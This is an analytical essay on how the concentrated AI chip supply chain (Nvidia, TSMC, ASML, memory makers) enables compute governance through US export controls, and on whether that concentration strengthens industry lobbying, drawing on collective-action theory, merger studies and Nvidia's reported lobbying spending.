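# Chip supply concentration as a means of governing AI and a source of industry lobbying power

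## Which firms control the supply of AI chips, and why does that make it governable?

AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them working together in a data centre. Only a few firms can do the hardest steps in making these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

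Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to these chips and to the data centres that house them ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). The United States has practised a form of it since October 2022, when it restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. A government that cannot monitor every AI developer may be able to regulate a handful of suppliers instead. But those suppliers include some of the richest companies in the world, and they stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on how the rules are written, so it is unclear whether a concentrated chip industry makes such rules more or less likely to last.

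### One chip's route to the data centre

Nvidia designs the Blackwell generation of accelerators, which it began shipping in late 2024, but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out about 208 billion transistors across two pieces of silicon. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold 74% of the market for that software, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a single-author preprint that compiles market-share estimates for each layer of the AI supply chain.

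Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, which prints it onto silicon wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a laser strikes droplets of molten tin and mirrors focus the resulting light onto the wafer. Only ASML makes the machines that do this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says they took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, which is why nobody expects a second supplier soon. It adds that some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips by other methods, with a significant loss of efficiency.

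Recent numbers are hardest to find for fabrication. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Akimitsu reports that 92% of leading-edge fabrication is in Taiwan, but that number comes from a 2021 study. TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, which moves some production out of Taiwan without adding another firm.

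Each AI accelerator carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the entire market for this memory, and SK Hynix is Nvidia's main source, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging, of which it performs roughly 90%. That share depends on how many rival methods are counted as part of the same market, because the process Akimitsu measures, CoWoS, is TSMC's own.

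Server makers build the packaged chips into racks, and most of the racks go to very large buyers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn 63% of the world's revenue from cloud infrastructure, or renting out computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

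### Putting the steps on one scale

Economists usually summarise such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market, in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The HHI squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results, so large firms count for much more than small ones. A hundred firms with 1% each give an HHI of 100, and a single firm with the whole market gives 10,000. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 90 × 90 = 8,100, and the remaining tenth adds at most 100 more, if one rival holds all of it, for a total of 8,200. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

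Akimitsu's preprint carries the date 3 August 2026, and its values stand as of July:

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

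Shares of 57, 22 and 21% give exactly the memory figure of 4,174. But the inputs are less precise than the four-digit results suggest. Most come from trade analysts rather than audited counts, and the cloud figure uses revenue from all cloud services as a stand-in for installed AI chips. I would trust the ordering more than any single value.

A high HHI also does not prove that a firm has power over its customers. Akimitsu accepts that a large share may mean little where rivals can enter easily or the buyer is also powerful. A step is a chokepoint only if buyers cannot work around it, and the harm then comes from losing the input, whatever its price. The preprint derives this from the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. Gallium, a metal used in some electronics, is a negligible part of a chip's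 cost, so even a steep price rise barely changes that cost. But a chipmaker that needs gallium and cannot get any has no product to sell. Export controls also work by withholding the good from buyers.

### How large is Nvidia's share?

Estimates of Nvidia's share range from 62.5% to about 90%, mostly because they count different things. The newest, from Epoch AI, covers computing power shipped between April and June 2026. Hindustan Times reports the shares as 62.5% for Nvidia, 25.4% for Google, 4.6% for Amazon, 4.1% for AMD and 3.2% for China's Huawei. The same article cites a New York Times estimate that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips used in big AI projects. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%.

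Epoch AI's method is the most open of the three. *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts and press reports to estimate how many chips each designer has shipped, then converts them into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's most widely used chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. For most estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom, and the database covers only the five largest designers. Squaring the five firms' shares for April to June 2026 and adding them up gives an HHI of about 4,600, equivalent to a market of slightly more than two equal firms. That is far above the 1,800 line, but the market still has a serious second supplier.

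Google designs its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs). For years it kept them for itself and its cloud customers, but it now sells them to other companies too. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) lists Apple, Meta and Oracle among the clients and quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that TPU sales will grow from an estimated $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028. Switching from Nvidia's chips is still slow and costly, partly because many developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

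Google's rise changes less for a regulator than it might seem from market shares. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC fabricates the custom chips of all five of the largest cloud and internet companies. It also supplies Nvidia and AMD, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on the same manufacturer. Both designers are also subject to US government regulation. Huawei is the exception on both counts, but its share is small.

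### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier for a government to control than the other inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They give four reasons.

The computing used to train frontier models is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.

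Computing power is also excludable, meaning that an owner can keep others from using it. To run a calculation on a chip, a person must either possess the chip or rent time from whoever does, and the holder can disconnect an unwanted user. By contrast, once somebody has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

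Computing power can also be measured. An inspector can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory capacity and rate of communication with other chips. No comparable measure exists for a research team's talent.

The last property is the concentration of supply, which Sastry and colleagues regard as strengthening the other three. An authority that wants to know where the chips are can begin with the order books of a few designers. Epoch AI's work offers some evidence for this. With no legal powers, it can estimate the world's output of accelerators to within a factor of about two, and its most reliable numbers are for Nvidia, which discloses the most. If the same number of chips came from two hundred manufacturers, no outsider could attempt such an estimate.

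Having few suppliers also simplifies licensing, because officials deal repeatedly with the same applicants, who have compliance departments and a lot to lose from a violation. Refusing a license is effective because the buyer has few other suppliers. A buyer who cannot get an advanced chip from Nvidia, AMD or Google can build one only with access to fabrication, memory and packaging, each of which is a chokepoint or close to one. Refusing to sell accelerators affects what a buyer can train this year, while refusing to sell lithography machines limits what its domestic industry can make for years afterwards.

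These advantages are strongest when a chip is first sold. After it leaves the factory, it can pass through many resellers, data centres and tenants. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the American controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after the sale, notice when a middleman diverts it through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent power in the cloud or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Ansari proposes building monitoring into the hardware, which would again mean relying on the few firms that design and make it, and the most useful versions would take years to develop.

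Controlling the supply of chips does not address some risks. Sastry and colleagues mention specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little computing power, and better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the chips it already has. They argue that compute is a good place to intervene, alongside other kinds of regulation.

### Whose chokepoints?

The idea that a state can use a hub in the world economy to put pressure on others is older than the AI chip controls. Its best-known statement is *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which argues that international networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses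 of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) summarizes this as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub to collect information or shut other countries out only if it has both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give it orders. The United States and its allies had both in financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, so they could collect information and also shut countries out. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over data, but it could not cut another state off because it had no institutions for doing so.

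The theory was not originally tested on chips, but it fits them reasonably well. The complication is that Washington has direct authority over Nvidia but no ordinary authority over ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix, so it must either persuade allied governments or find a legal way to reach foreign companies.

There are reasons to doubt how far this power extends. Farrell and Newman argued against an earlier view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that networks have several hubs and that lopsided dependence fades as alternatives emerge. Something like this may have begun in accelerator design, with Google as a second hub, but there is no sign of it in EUV lithography. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls. The article asks whether today's controls on China are as powerful as their advocates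 claim, and whether the debate has ignored some of their drawbacks.

Another such drawback is that other countries can copy these controls. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 9,804 for it. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States had begun to have its own methods used against it.

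### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls and grants export licences, has the power to give these orders. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The Act covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. It gave the controls a permanent legal basis after years in which presidents had kept them in force through emergency powers. It also lets BIS act without first publishing a draft rule and taking comments, as agencies usually must.

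BIS uses performance thresholds to decide which chips go on its list of controlled goods. Under the October 2023 rule, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is handling. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Anyone can check whether a chip exceeds a numerical limit, but engineers can also design chips to stay below it. After the rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a score of about 2,400.

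To sell a controlled chip to a restricted destination, a company must apply to BIS for a licence and name the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. BIS can also announce in advance how it will treat a class of applications, from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. A change in that policy can open or close a market without any change to the threshold.

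The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories depend on American tools, so their chips can fall under the rule even when they ship directly from Taiwan to China. BIS used this power against Huawei in 2020 and wrote new versions of the rule for advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022. The rule depends on concentration because it works only while chipmakers cannot easily equip a factory without American suppliers.

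The Entity List restricts sales to specific foreign companies, institutes and individuals that US officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. Anyone selling them goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, often even for products that other buyers in the same country can get without one. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020.

With these powers, BIS can change the terms of trade for a whole industry in a single document, without a vote in Congress, and it can reverse the change in the same way. Another American attempt at compute governance, an executive order of October 2023, required developers to report very large training runs and the biggest computing clusters. Ansari takes the order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, which may well be right, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The chip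 controls have survived longer, but they affect a few wealthy companies that know exactly what each restriction costs them and have every reason to lobby, and the market may not stay this concentrated. A chokepoint makes a rule easy to write and enforce, but it is unclear whether it also makes the rule hard to undo.

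## Why would the same few firms be strong lobbyists, and does the evidence agree?

Nvidia, like any company, has an obvious reason to fight an export rule that costs it billions of dollars. The claim that concentration increases lobbying is stronger: a few large firms will fight harder than a thousand small ones with the same total amount to lose. The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument for this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

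### Who pays for the campaign?

Olson studied benefits that reach every member of a group, even those who did nothing to bring them about, such as the defeat of a costly regulation. If BIS drops a rule, every chip company is spared, whether or not it lobbied. Each company would rather let the others pay for the lobbying, which economists call free riding, and if they all think this way, nobody pays.

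Suppose a rule would cost an industry $10 billion, and a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut its chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to the industry. A firm with 86% of the market gains $86 million from it, so it will pay for the whole campaign and come out $76 million ahead. If the industry consists of 1,000 equal firms, each gains only $100,000, so none will spend $10 million on the campaign.

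The thousand firms could in principle split the cost at $10,000 each. But each firm's $10,000 would pay for a thousandth of the campaign and lower the rule's chance of passing by 0.001 percentage points. Since the rule would cost each firm $10 million, that contribution would save the firm $100 on average, or one cent per dollar spent. The firm with 86% of the market would save $8.60 per dollar.

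In general, a firm will pay for a campaign alone if

$$s \times \Delta p \times L > C$$

where *s* is its share of the industry's loss, Δ*p* is the fall in the rule's chance of passing, *L* is the industry's total loss and *C* is the price of the campaign. With these numbers the firm needs a share above 10%. Olson called a group with at least one such member a privileged group. On Epoch AI's shares for April to June 2026, both Nvidia (62.5%) and Google (25.4%) would qualify, and Amazon (4.6%) would not. If the campaign cost $70 million, neither Nvidia nor Google would pay for it alone, but the two could still strike a bargain, and each would notice if the other failed to pay. Real rules rarely spread their costs in proportion to market share, though, and a firm that expects a rule to hurt its rivals more may stay out of the fight.

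Even a dominant firm spends a little less on lobbying than a united industry would, because it stops when another dollar would save it less than a dollar. If the firm has 86% of the market, another dollar at that point would still save the whole industry about $1.16.

The people who benefit from a rule face the same problem as the thousand firms, but on a larger scale. Suppose the same rule is worth $20 billion to 340 million Americans because it makes a war or a cyberattack less likely. That is twice what the rule costs, but each person's share is only about $59. Raising the chance of getting the rule by one percentage point is worth 59 cents to each person, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. Olson's argument therefore predicts that Nvidia will lobby heavily against export controls and that hardly anyone outside government will lobby for them.

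Large groups can overcome this problem in several ways. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), questioned the assumption that every contribution adds the same amount of influence. If later contributions add more than early ones, a few committed members can start a campaign that others then find worth joining. Olson himself noted that large groups can attract members with private benefits such as insurance or trade journals. Gunnar Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), argued that consumers, patients and retirees have often won representation because officials see them as more legitimate than an industry arguing for its own interests. In the chip case, the public also has help from the Defense Department and several congressional committees, which exist partly to protect national security.

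### Which rules should an industry win?

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought Olson's argument applied to only some kinds of politics. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The category names in the table are his, and the chip examples are added here.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
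|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: a rule that makes chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones | Entrepreneurial politics: export controls on AI chips |
| Costs fall on many | Client politics: subsidies for chip factories | Majoritarian politics: tax-funded basic research |

Wilson expected a rule that costs a few firms a lot and helps everyone a little to pass only when a skilled political "entrepreneur" champions it, usually with the help of a scandal or a crisis. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is the standard example, and national security officials in the Biden administration played a similar part in the chip controls of 2022. Such a rule is vulnerable later, because the companies that bear the cost are still there after the entrepreneur has moved on.

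Subsidies are easier to pass because the recipients know who they are and each taxpayer loses very little. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which gave chipmakers billions of dollars to build factories in the United States. Two months later BIS restricted their sales to China. Wilson's table can explain both results, but concentration alone cannot, because neither the number of firms nor their wealth had changed in between.

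George Stigler was more pessimistic about regulation than Wilson. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors or holding up prices. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, describe this early work as a "market for regulation", in which agencies protect industries in exchange for political support. They add that this work offers little insight into how firms influence regulators.

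Export controls fit Stigler's theory poorly, because Nvidia did not ask for them and they reduced its sales. Stigler acknowledged that some regulations burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but treated them as exceptions. His theory is more useful for predicting what happens once a control exists. It predicts that chip companies will try to turn the rules to their advantage, for example by supporting restrictions on Chinese competitors while opposing restrictions on their own sales. It also predicts that an established firm may come to like a licensing system that new entrants find expensive to navigate.

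### Influence that needs no lobbyist

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has power over governments even when it does not lobby, which political scientists call structural power. Companies decide where to invest and whom to employ. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it usually cannot order the company to build a factory, so the government has to offer inducements. Politicians lose elections in bad economies, so they tend to avoid policies that might scare off investment, often before any company has complained.

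For chips, this predicts that the firms hardest to replace will have more influence than their lobbying budgets would suggest. An official who fears that a rule will slow the construction of American data centres, or leave Nvidia with less money for research, may soften it without meeting a lobbyist. But the fear has to be plausible, and Nvidia would hurt itself if it answered an export control by withholding chips from American customers. Its structural power therefore rests more on predictions about research spending and foreign competition than on any threat to stop supply.

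Officials base policy partly on predictions, so firms can gain influence by shaping what they expect. Heinrich, in *Beyond formal politics*, describes this as "epistemic business power", which firms exercise by communicating strategically to shape what policymakers, experts, journalists and the public believe. For example, a chip supplier might argue that export controls will drive Chinese buyers to Huawei and help it catch up. The prediction may be true, but the company with the most detailed knowledge of the market would also profit if officials accepted it.

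To set a technical threshold, BIS needs to know how a chip performs and which cheaper chip a buyer could use instead, and chip designers know these things best. Groll and O'Halloran write that an agency that relies heavily on industry expertise is more likely to give up its legal rule-making authority to the industry in practice. Concentration probably makes this worse, because an agency that depends on one dominant supplier has fewer other companies it can consult to check that supplier's claims. If this is right, the industry should have more influence over the definitions in a rule than over whether the rule exists.

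Groll and O'Halloran also present a formal model in which a company can get its way without lobbying. Let *x* be the strictness of the final rule, with zero being what the industry wants and *x*<sub>A</sub> what the agency wants. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry can then weaken it with testimony, legal threats and other pressure. This costs the industry money, at a rate α, and costs the agency trouble, at a rate β. The agency anticipates the pressure, and the final outcome is

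$$x = x_A - \frac{\beta}{2\alpha}$$

unless that would be below zero, in which case the rule has no strictness at all. If the agency wants a strictness of 10, α is 1 and β is 4, the outcome is 8. If lobbying becomes cheap for the industry and α falls to 0.2, the outcome is zero. The industry then spends nothing, because the agency has already proposed what it wants.

A company that spends little on lobbying may have no influence, or so much that it does not need to spend anything. Any study that measures power by lobbying expenditure will miss the second kind of company.

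### Do concentrated firms lobby more?

Three claims are easy to confuse: that firms in concentrated industries lobby more, that they win more often, and that concentration is the reason. A company can spend heavily on lobbying and still lose. It can also win because it is large, even if its industry has twenty other large companies and so isn't concentrated.

The best evidence that concentration increases lobbying comes from mergers, which reduce the number of firms on a known date. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) followed American companies that publish accounts, most of them publicly listed, from 1999 to 2017. They treated companies that would eventually merge as one unit from the start and added up their lobbying spending in each half-year. If two firms each spent $200,000 before merging, their combined spending was therefore $400,000, and lobbying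 increased only if the merged firm spent more than that.

They first compared each unit's lobbying spending before and after a merger with that of non-merging companies, adjusting for revenue, industry trends and the election cycle. Lobbying spending rose by about $70,000 per half-year. But something else might have caused both the merger and the lobbying. For example, cheap foreign competition could push companies to merge and to ask for tariffs.

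To deal with this, Cowgill and colleagues used the timing of merger waves. When a wave hits an industry, companies that earn most of their revenue there become more likely to merge, for reasons that may have little to do with their own political plans. The researchers predicted each company's mergers from its initial mix of industries and the timing of the waves, then measured only the change in lobbying associated with those predictions. The estimated increase was larger, at about $140,000 to $180,000 per half-year. Across the two methods, the increase was roughly 15 to 35% of what merging firms usually spent.

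Mergers also brought new firms into politics. Only 8% of the companies lobbied at the start of the period. After a merger, a company's chance of having set up its own lobbying team rose by 1.5 percentage points on the first method and about 7 on the second. Companies that set one up lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. A chip company that hires a Washington staff to fight one export rule will probably still have that staff when BIS writes the next one.

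The increase was larger when the merging companies were large and when they belonged to the same industry. Trade associations also spent between $154,000 and $209,000 more per half-year for each merger among their industry's companies. The companies' political action committees also gave more to election campaigns, but the evidence for this was weaker.

These results fit Olson's argument, but Cowgill and colleagues explain them differently, through what they call rent dissipation. Firms that win a favourable rule still have to compete with each other, so some of the gain goes to customers through lower prices. A merged firm keeps more of the gain, so it has more reason to lobby.

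In the model, two firms sell the same product, and favourable regulation, *R*, raises the price customers will pay. Together the firms earn 2/9 of (*A* + *R* − 1)², where *A* is the size of the market. If they merge, they earn 1/4 of that amount, an eighth more than before. If *A* is 11 and the regulator's resistance to bending the rules is 1, the separate firms spend a total of 32 on lobbying and obtain an *R* of 8, while the merged firm spends 50 and obtains an *R* of 10. The model assumes that the two firms coordinate their lobbying perfectly even before the merger, so free riding doesn't explain the difference.

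Permission to sell in China is likewise worth more to a company with few rivals there, because the company can charge a higher price. So Olson's theory and the merger model both predict heavy lobbying by Nvidia, and the merger data cannot distinguish between them.

Cowgill and colleagues accept that a merger could also reduce lobbying. In their basic model, all firms want the same regulation. But if a market leader lobbies for a rule that protects it and a challenger lobbies against the rule, a merger between them removes the conflict and saves the money both were spending on it. Concentration should therefore raise lobbying most where firms agree. Nvidia and AMD both want to sell accelerators to China, so they agree on export controls, but they might well disagree on a rule that favoured one company's designs.

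Chip buyers also have their own interests. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* reports that about half of all manufacturing output is used as an input by other producers. Its data from more than 40 countries support a model in which producers of an input and the companies that buy it lobby against each other. Concentration among sellers matters less for lobbying if their customers are also large and well organised.

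### Alone or through an association?

Concentration also seems to affect who does the lobbying. Bombardini and Trebbi (2012), in *Competition and Political Organization*, matched American lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001 to several hundred manufacturing sectors. They then calculated the share of each sector's lobbying that came from individual firms rather than trade associations.

In roughly 40 to 55% of sectors, individual firms did more than nine tenths of the lobbying, and in another 15 to 20%, associations did. Firms tended to lobby alone in sectors where the four largest had a bigger share of output and where products were harder to substitute for one another. The link between concentration and lobbying alone was positive in every version of the analysis, but it weakened after accounting for substitutability, and in one version it could not be distinguished from chance.

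A simple reading of Olson would not predict this, since free riding should make joint lobbying hardest in sectors with many competitors. Bombardini and Trebbi explain it with tariffs. A firm can lobby for a tariff on imports that compete with its own product, or join its rivals in asking for a tariff on the whole sector. If its product is much like everyone else's, a tariff on that product alone helps little, because customers will switch to another domestic brand when the price goes up. The firm does better if all prices rise together, even though some rivals will contribute less than their share to the lobbying. A firm with a distinctive product can keep its customers at a higher price, so it needs allies less.

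Nvidia has a distinctive product, partly because of its CUDA software. If the argument is right, Nvidia should do much of its lobbying in its own name, for rules that suit its chips, and rely less on the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main American trade association of chip companies.

Firms may not gain an advantage by lobbying individually. In an earlier working paper, Bombardini and Trebbi found that sectors that lobbied mainly through associations obtained higher tariffs and other trade barriers than sectors whose firms lobbied individually. They left the reason open, but officials may take a request more seriously when a whole industry makes it. If so, a concentrated industry might spend more on lobbying than a fragmented one and still get less for its money.

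### Is concentration the cause?

Large firms lobby more than small ones in almost every industry, and concentrated industries contain large firms, so some of the apparent effect of concentration may be due to size. The merger study handles this problem better than most because it adjusts for revenue, and because a merged company is about as large as its parts were together. It also found little sign that companies lobbied more in the six months before a merger, as they might have done to win approval.

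The merger study by Cowgill and colleagues is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. A merger changes a company's management and product range as well as its number of competitors, and any of these changes could affect its politics. Cowgill and colleagues also cite McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), who compared whole industries and did not find a strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying spending. Bombardini and Trebbi's results are correlations, and they are more about who lobbies than about how much they lobby.

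Nvidia also differs from the average merging company because it became dominant mainly by selling more chips. Its market share and revenue grew together during the AI boom, so it is hard to tell how much it would lobby if it were just as rich but had ten equal competitors. A rise of $180,000 per half-year is tiny compared with the sums at stake in chip policy, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in this industry.

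The two explanations also differ on the effect of Nvidia losing market share. Olson's argument depends on whether a firm's share is above the level at which lobbying pays for itself, 10% in the worked example. A fall from 90% to 62.5% would leave Nvidia far above that level and reduce its lobbying only modestly. In the rent-dissipation model, new competition would also lower the price Nvidia could charge wherever it was allowed to sell, which would further weaken its motive to lobby.

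### Do they win more?

Evidence that lobbying works is much weaker than evidence that large firms do it. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues carried out the most ambitious test in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). To avoid the usual focus on famous cases, they drew a sample of organisations from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from front-page news to matters as obscure as the rates for clinical social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years to see who got what they wanted.

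Baumgartner and colleagues then compared each organisation's success with its lobbying expenditure, campaign contributions, membership and other resources. None of the correlations reached 0.10, the level at which differences in resources account for 1% of the differences in success. Businesses with more assets did slightly better, as did organisations that employed more former officials. Baumgartner and colleagues also report that about 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy.

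One reason is that lobbyists usually have opponents. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, found that businesses were richer than citizen groups, but that the two sides of an issue often had similar total resources because rich and poor groups joined the same coalitions. One of its examples is the American Bankers Association, which had money and contacts in every congressional district and spent years trying to stop credit unions from expanding, but repeatedly lost. The credit unions had a friendly image and a federal agency whose purpose was to keep their industry healthy.

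Another reason is that changing a law is difficult. The same paper describes a campaign to abolish a telephone tax that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The campaign had rich backers, nearly 100 supporting groups and no organised opposition, and only two members of the House voted against its bill. But the Senate ran out of time, the budget surplus disappeared and the bill failed. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

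Money may still matter. Existing policy reflects earlier fights, so a rich industry may already have much of what it wants and need only defend it. Companies may also spend most when they expect to lose, which would hide the effect of their spending. And two well-funded sides can cancel each other out even if either would have won unopposed.

The findings apply only partly to export controls. The sample leaned towards issues that involved Congress, and Baumgartner and colleagues say it may undercount those handled only by an agency, as chip controls largely are. The telephone companies needed the House, the Senate and the president to agree, while Nvidia may need only a new document from BIS. Defending existing policy is less of an advantage when a single decision can replace it. However, the study does resemble chip policy in another way. About 40% of its advocates were government officials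 who had taken a side, and Nvidia's most important opponents have been officials and members of Congress with their own views about China.

Other research finds more influence at the top. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts Baumgartner's results with those of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten heavily lobbying industries on policy questions from opinion polls, and found that these positions predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. Both results can be true, because money might make little difference among the thousands of ordinary organisations in Washington and still matter for the few at the top, which now include Nvidia. But officials may have agreed with the powerful groups anyway, so the match between those groups' positions and policy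 does not prove that they influenced it.

Lobbying can also benefit an industry when the rule it opposes passes. *When and why does business lose*, a study of the European Union, argues that business fails to get its preferred outcome more often than not. Most EU proposals concern market regulation, which companies tend to oppose, and most eventually become law, so business can usually only limit its losses. If lobbying turns a rule that would cost the industry $10 billion into one that costs $6 billion, the industry is still worse off than with no rule, but it has saved $4 billion, and the rule may no longer achieve its purpose. For compute governance, a weaker threshold or an easier licence could matter as much as repeal, but a study that records only whether a rule passed would count either change as a defeat for the industry.

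### When the public starts to care

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has an explanation for why the same business lobby can be very strong on one issue and weak on another. He studied the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, and his main finding was that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper 2012, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*), where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

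When few people are paying attention, politicians have little to gain from learning a technical subject, so they defer to the companies that already understand it. This changes when the issue becomes prominent. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, gives the example of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Conflicts of interest among accountants had previously interested only specialists. The scandal gave journalists a reason to learn the details and politicians a reason to act, and the usual methods of quiet influence stopped working.

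Culpepper (2021) later wrote in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that quiet politics still seemed "alive and well" despite a decade of populism. But companies and their opponents can both affect how prominent an issue becomes. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to the journal issue Culpepper was commenting on, concludes that salience is socially constructed and not a fixed property of a policy area. Heinrich likewise counts the power to shape an issue's salience among the things firms gain from strategic communication.

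Concentration could make prominence more likely, since a newspaper can write about Nvidia and its chief executive far more easily than about a thousand chip designers. The merger study partly tests this. Cowgill and colleagues measured how much of companies' calls with investors concerned political risk, and found no overall increase after a merger, though they found a small change for trade policy. But most of those companies were far less famous than Nvidia, and few sold anything that politicians regarded as a weapon in a contest with China.

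If Culpepper is right, Nvidia's lobbying should succeed most on details such as how BIS calculates a chip's performance score or what evidence a licence applicant must provide. It should do worse on whether China may buy a particular chip that voters have heard of, and Congress's turn against the company in 2026 may be an example. Olson's argument gives no reason to expect this difference, because Nvidia's share of the cost is the same whether or not the public is paying attention.

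## How do Nvidia and its trade association lobby?

In 2022, the year BIS first restricted its chips, Nvidia spent $90,000 lobbying the federal government. It already dominated the market for AI accelerators, so by Olson's argument it had reason to pay for a large campaign by itself, but it did not do so until 2025.

| Period | Nvidia's reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $90,000 |
| 2023 | $500,000 |
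| 2024 | $640,000 |
| 2025 | about $4.9 million |
| January to September 2026 | about $4.7 million |

Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, took the first two figures from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the third. The 2025 figure adds the $3.46 million that Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, counted for the first nine months to the $1.46 million in a filing for the last three, which Quiver Quantitative reproduces. In 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly spending of $1.29 million, $1.25 million and then $2.15 million, its first quarter above $2 million.

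Infobae also quotes higher totals from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group: $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. The group may have combined Nvidia's own reported total with the fees that its outside lobbying firms report separately. That would count some money twice, because a company's own total is supposed to include those fees.

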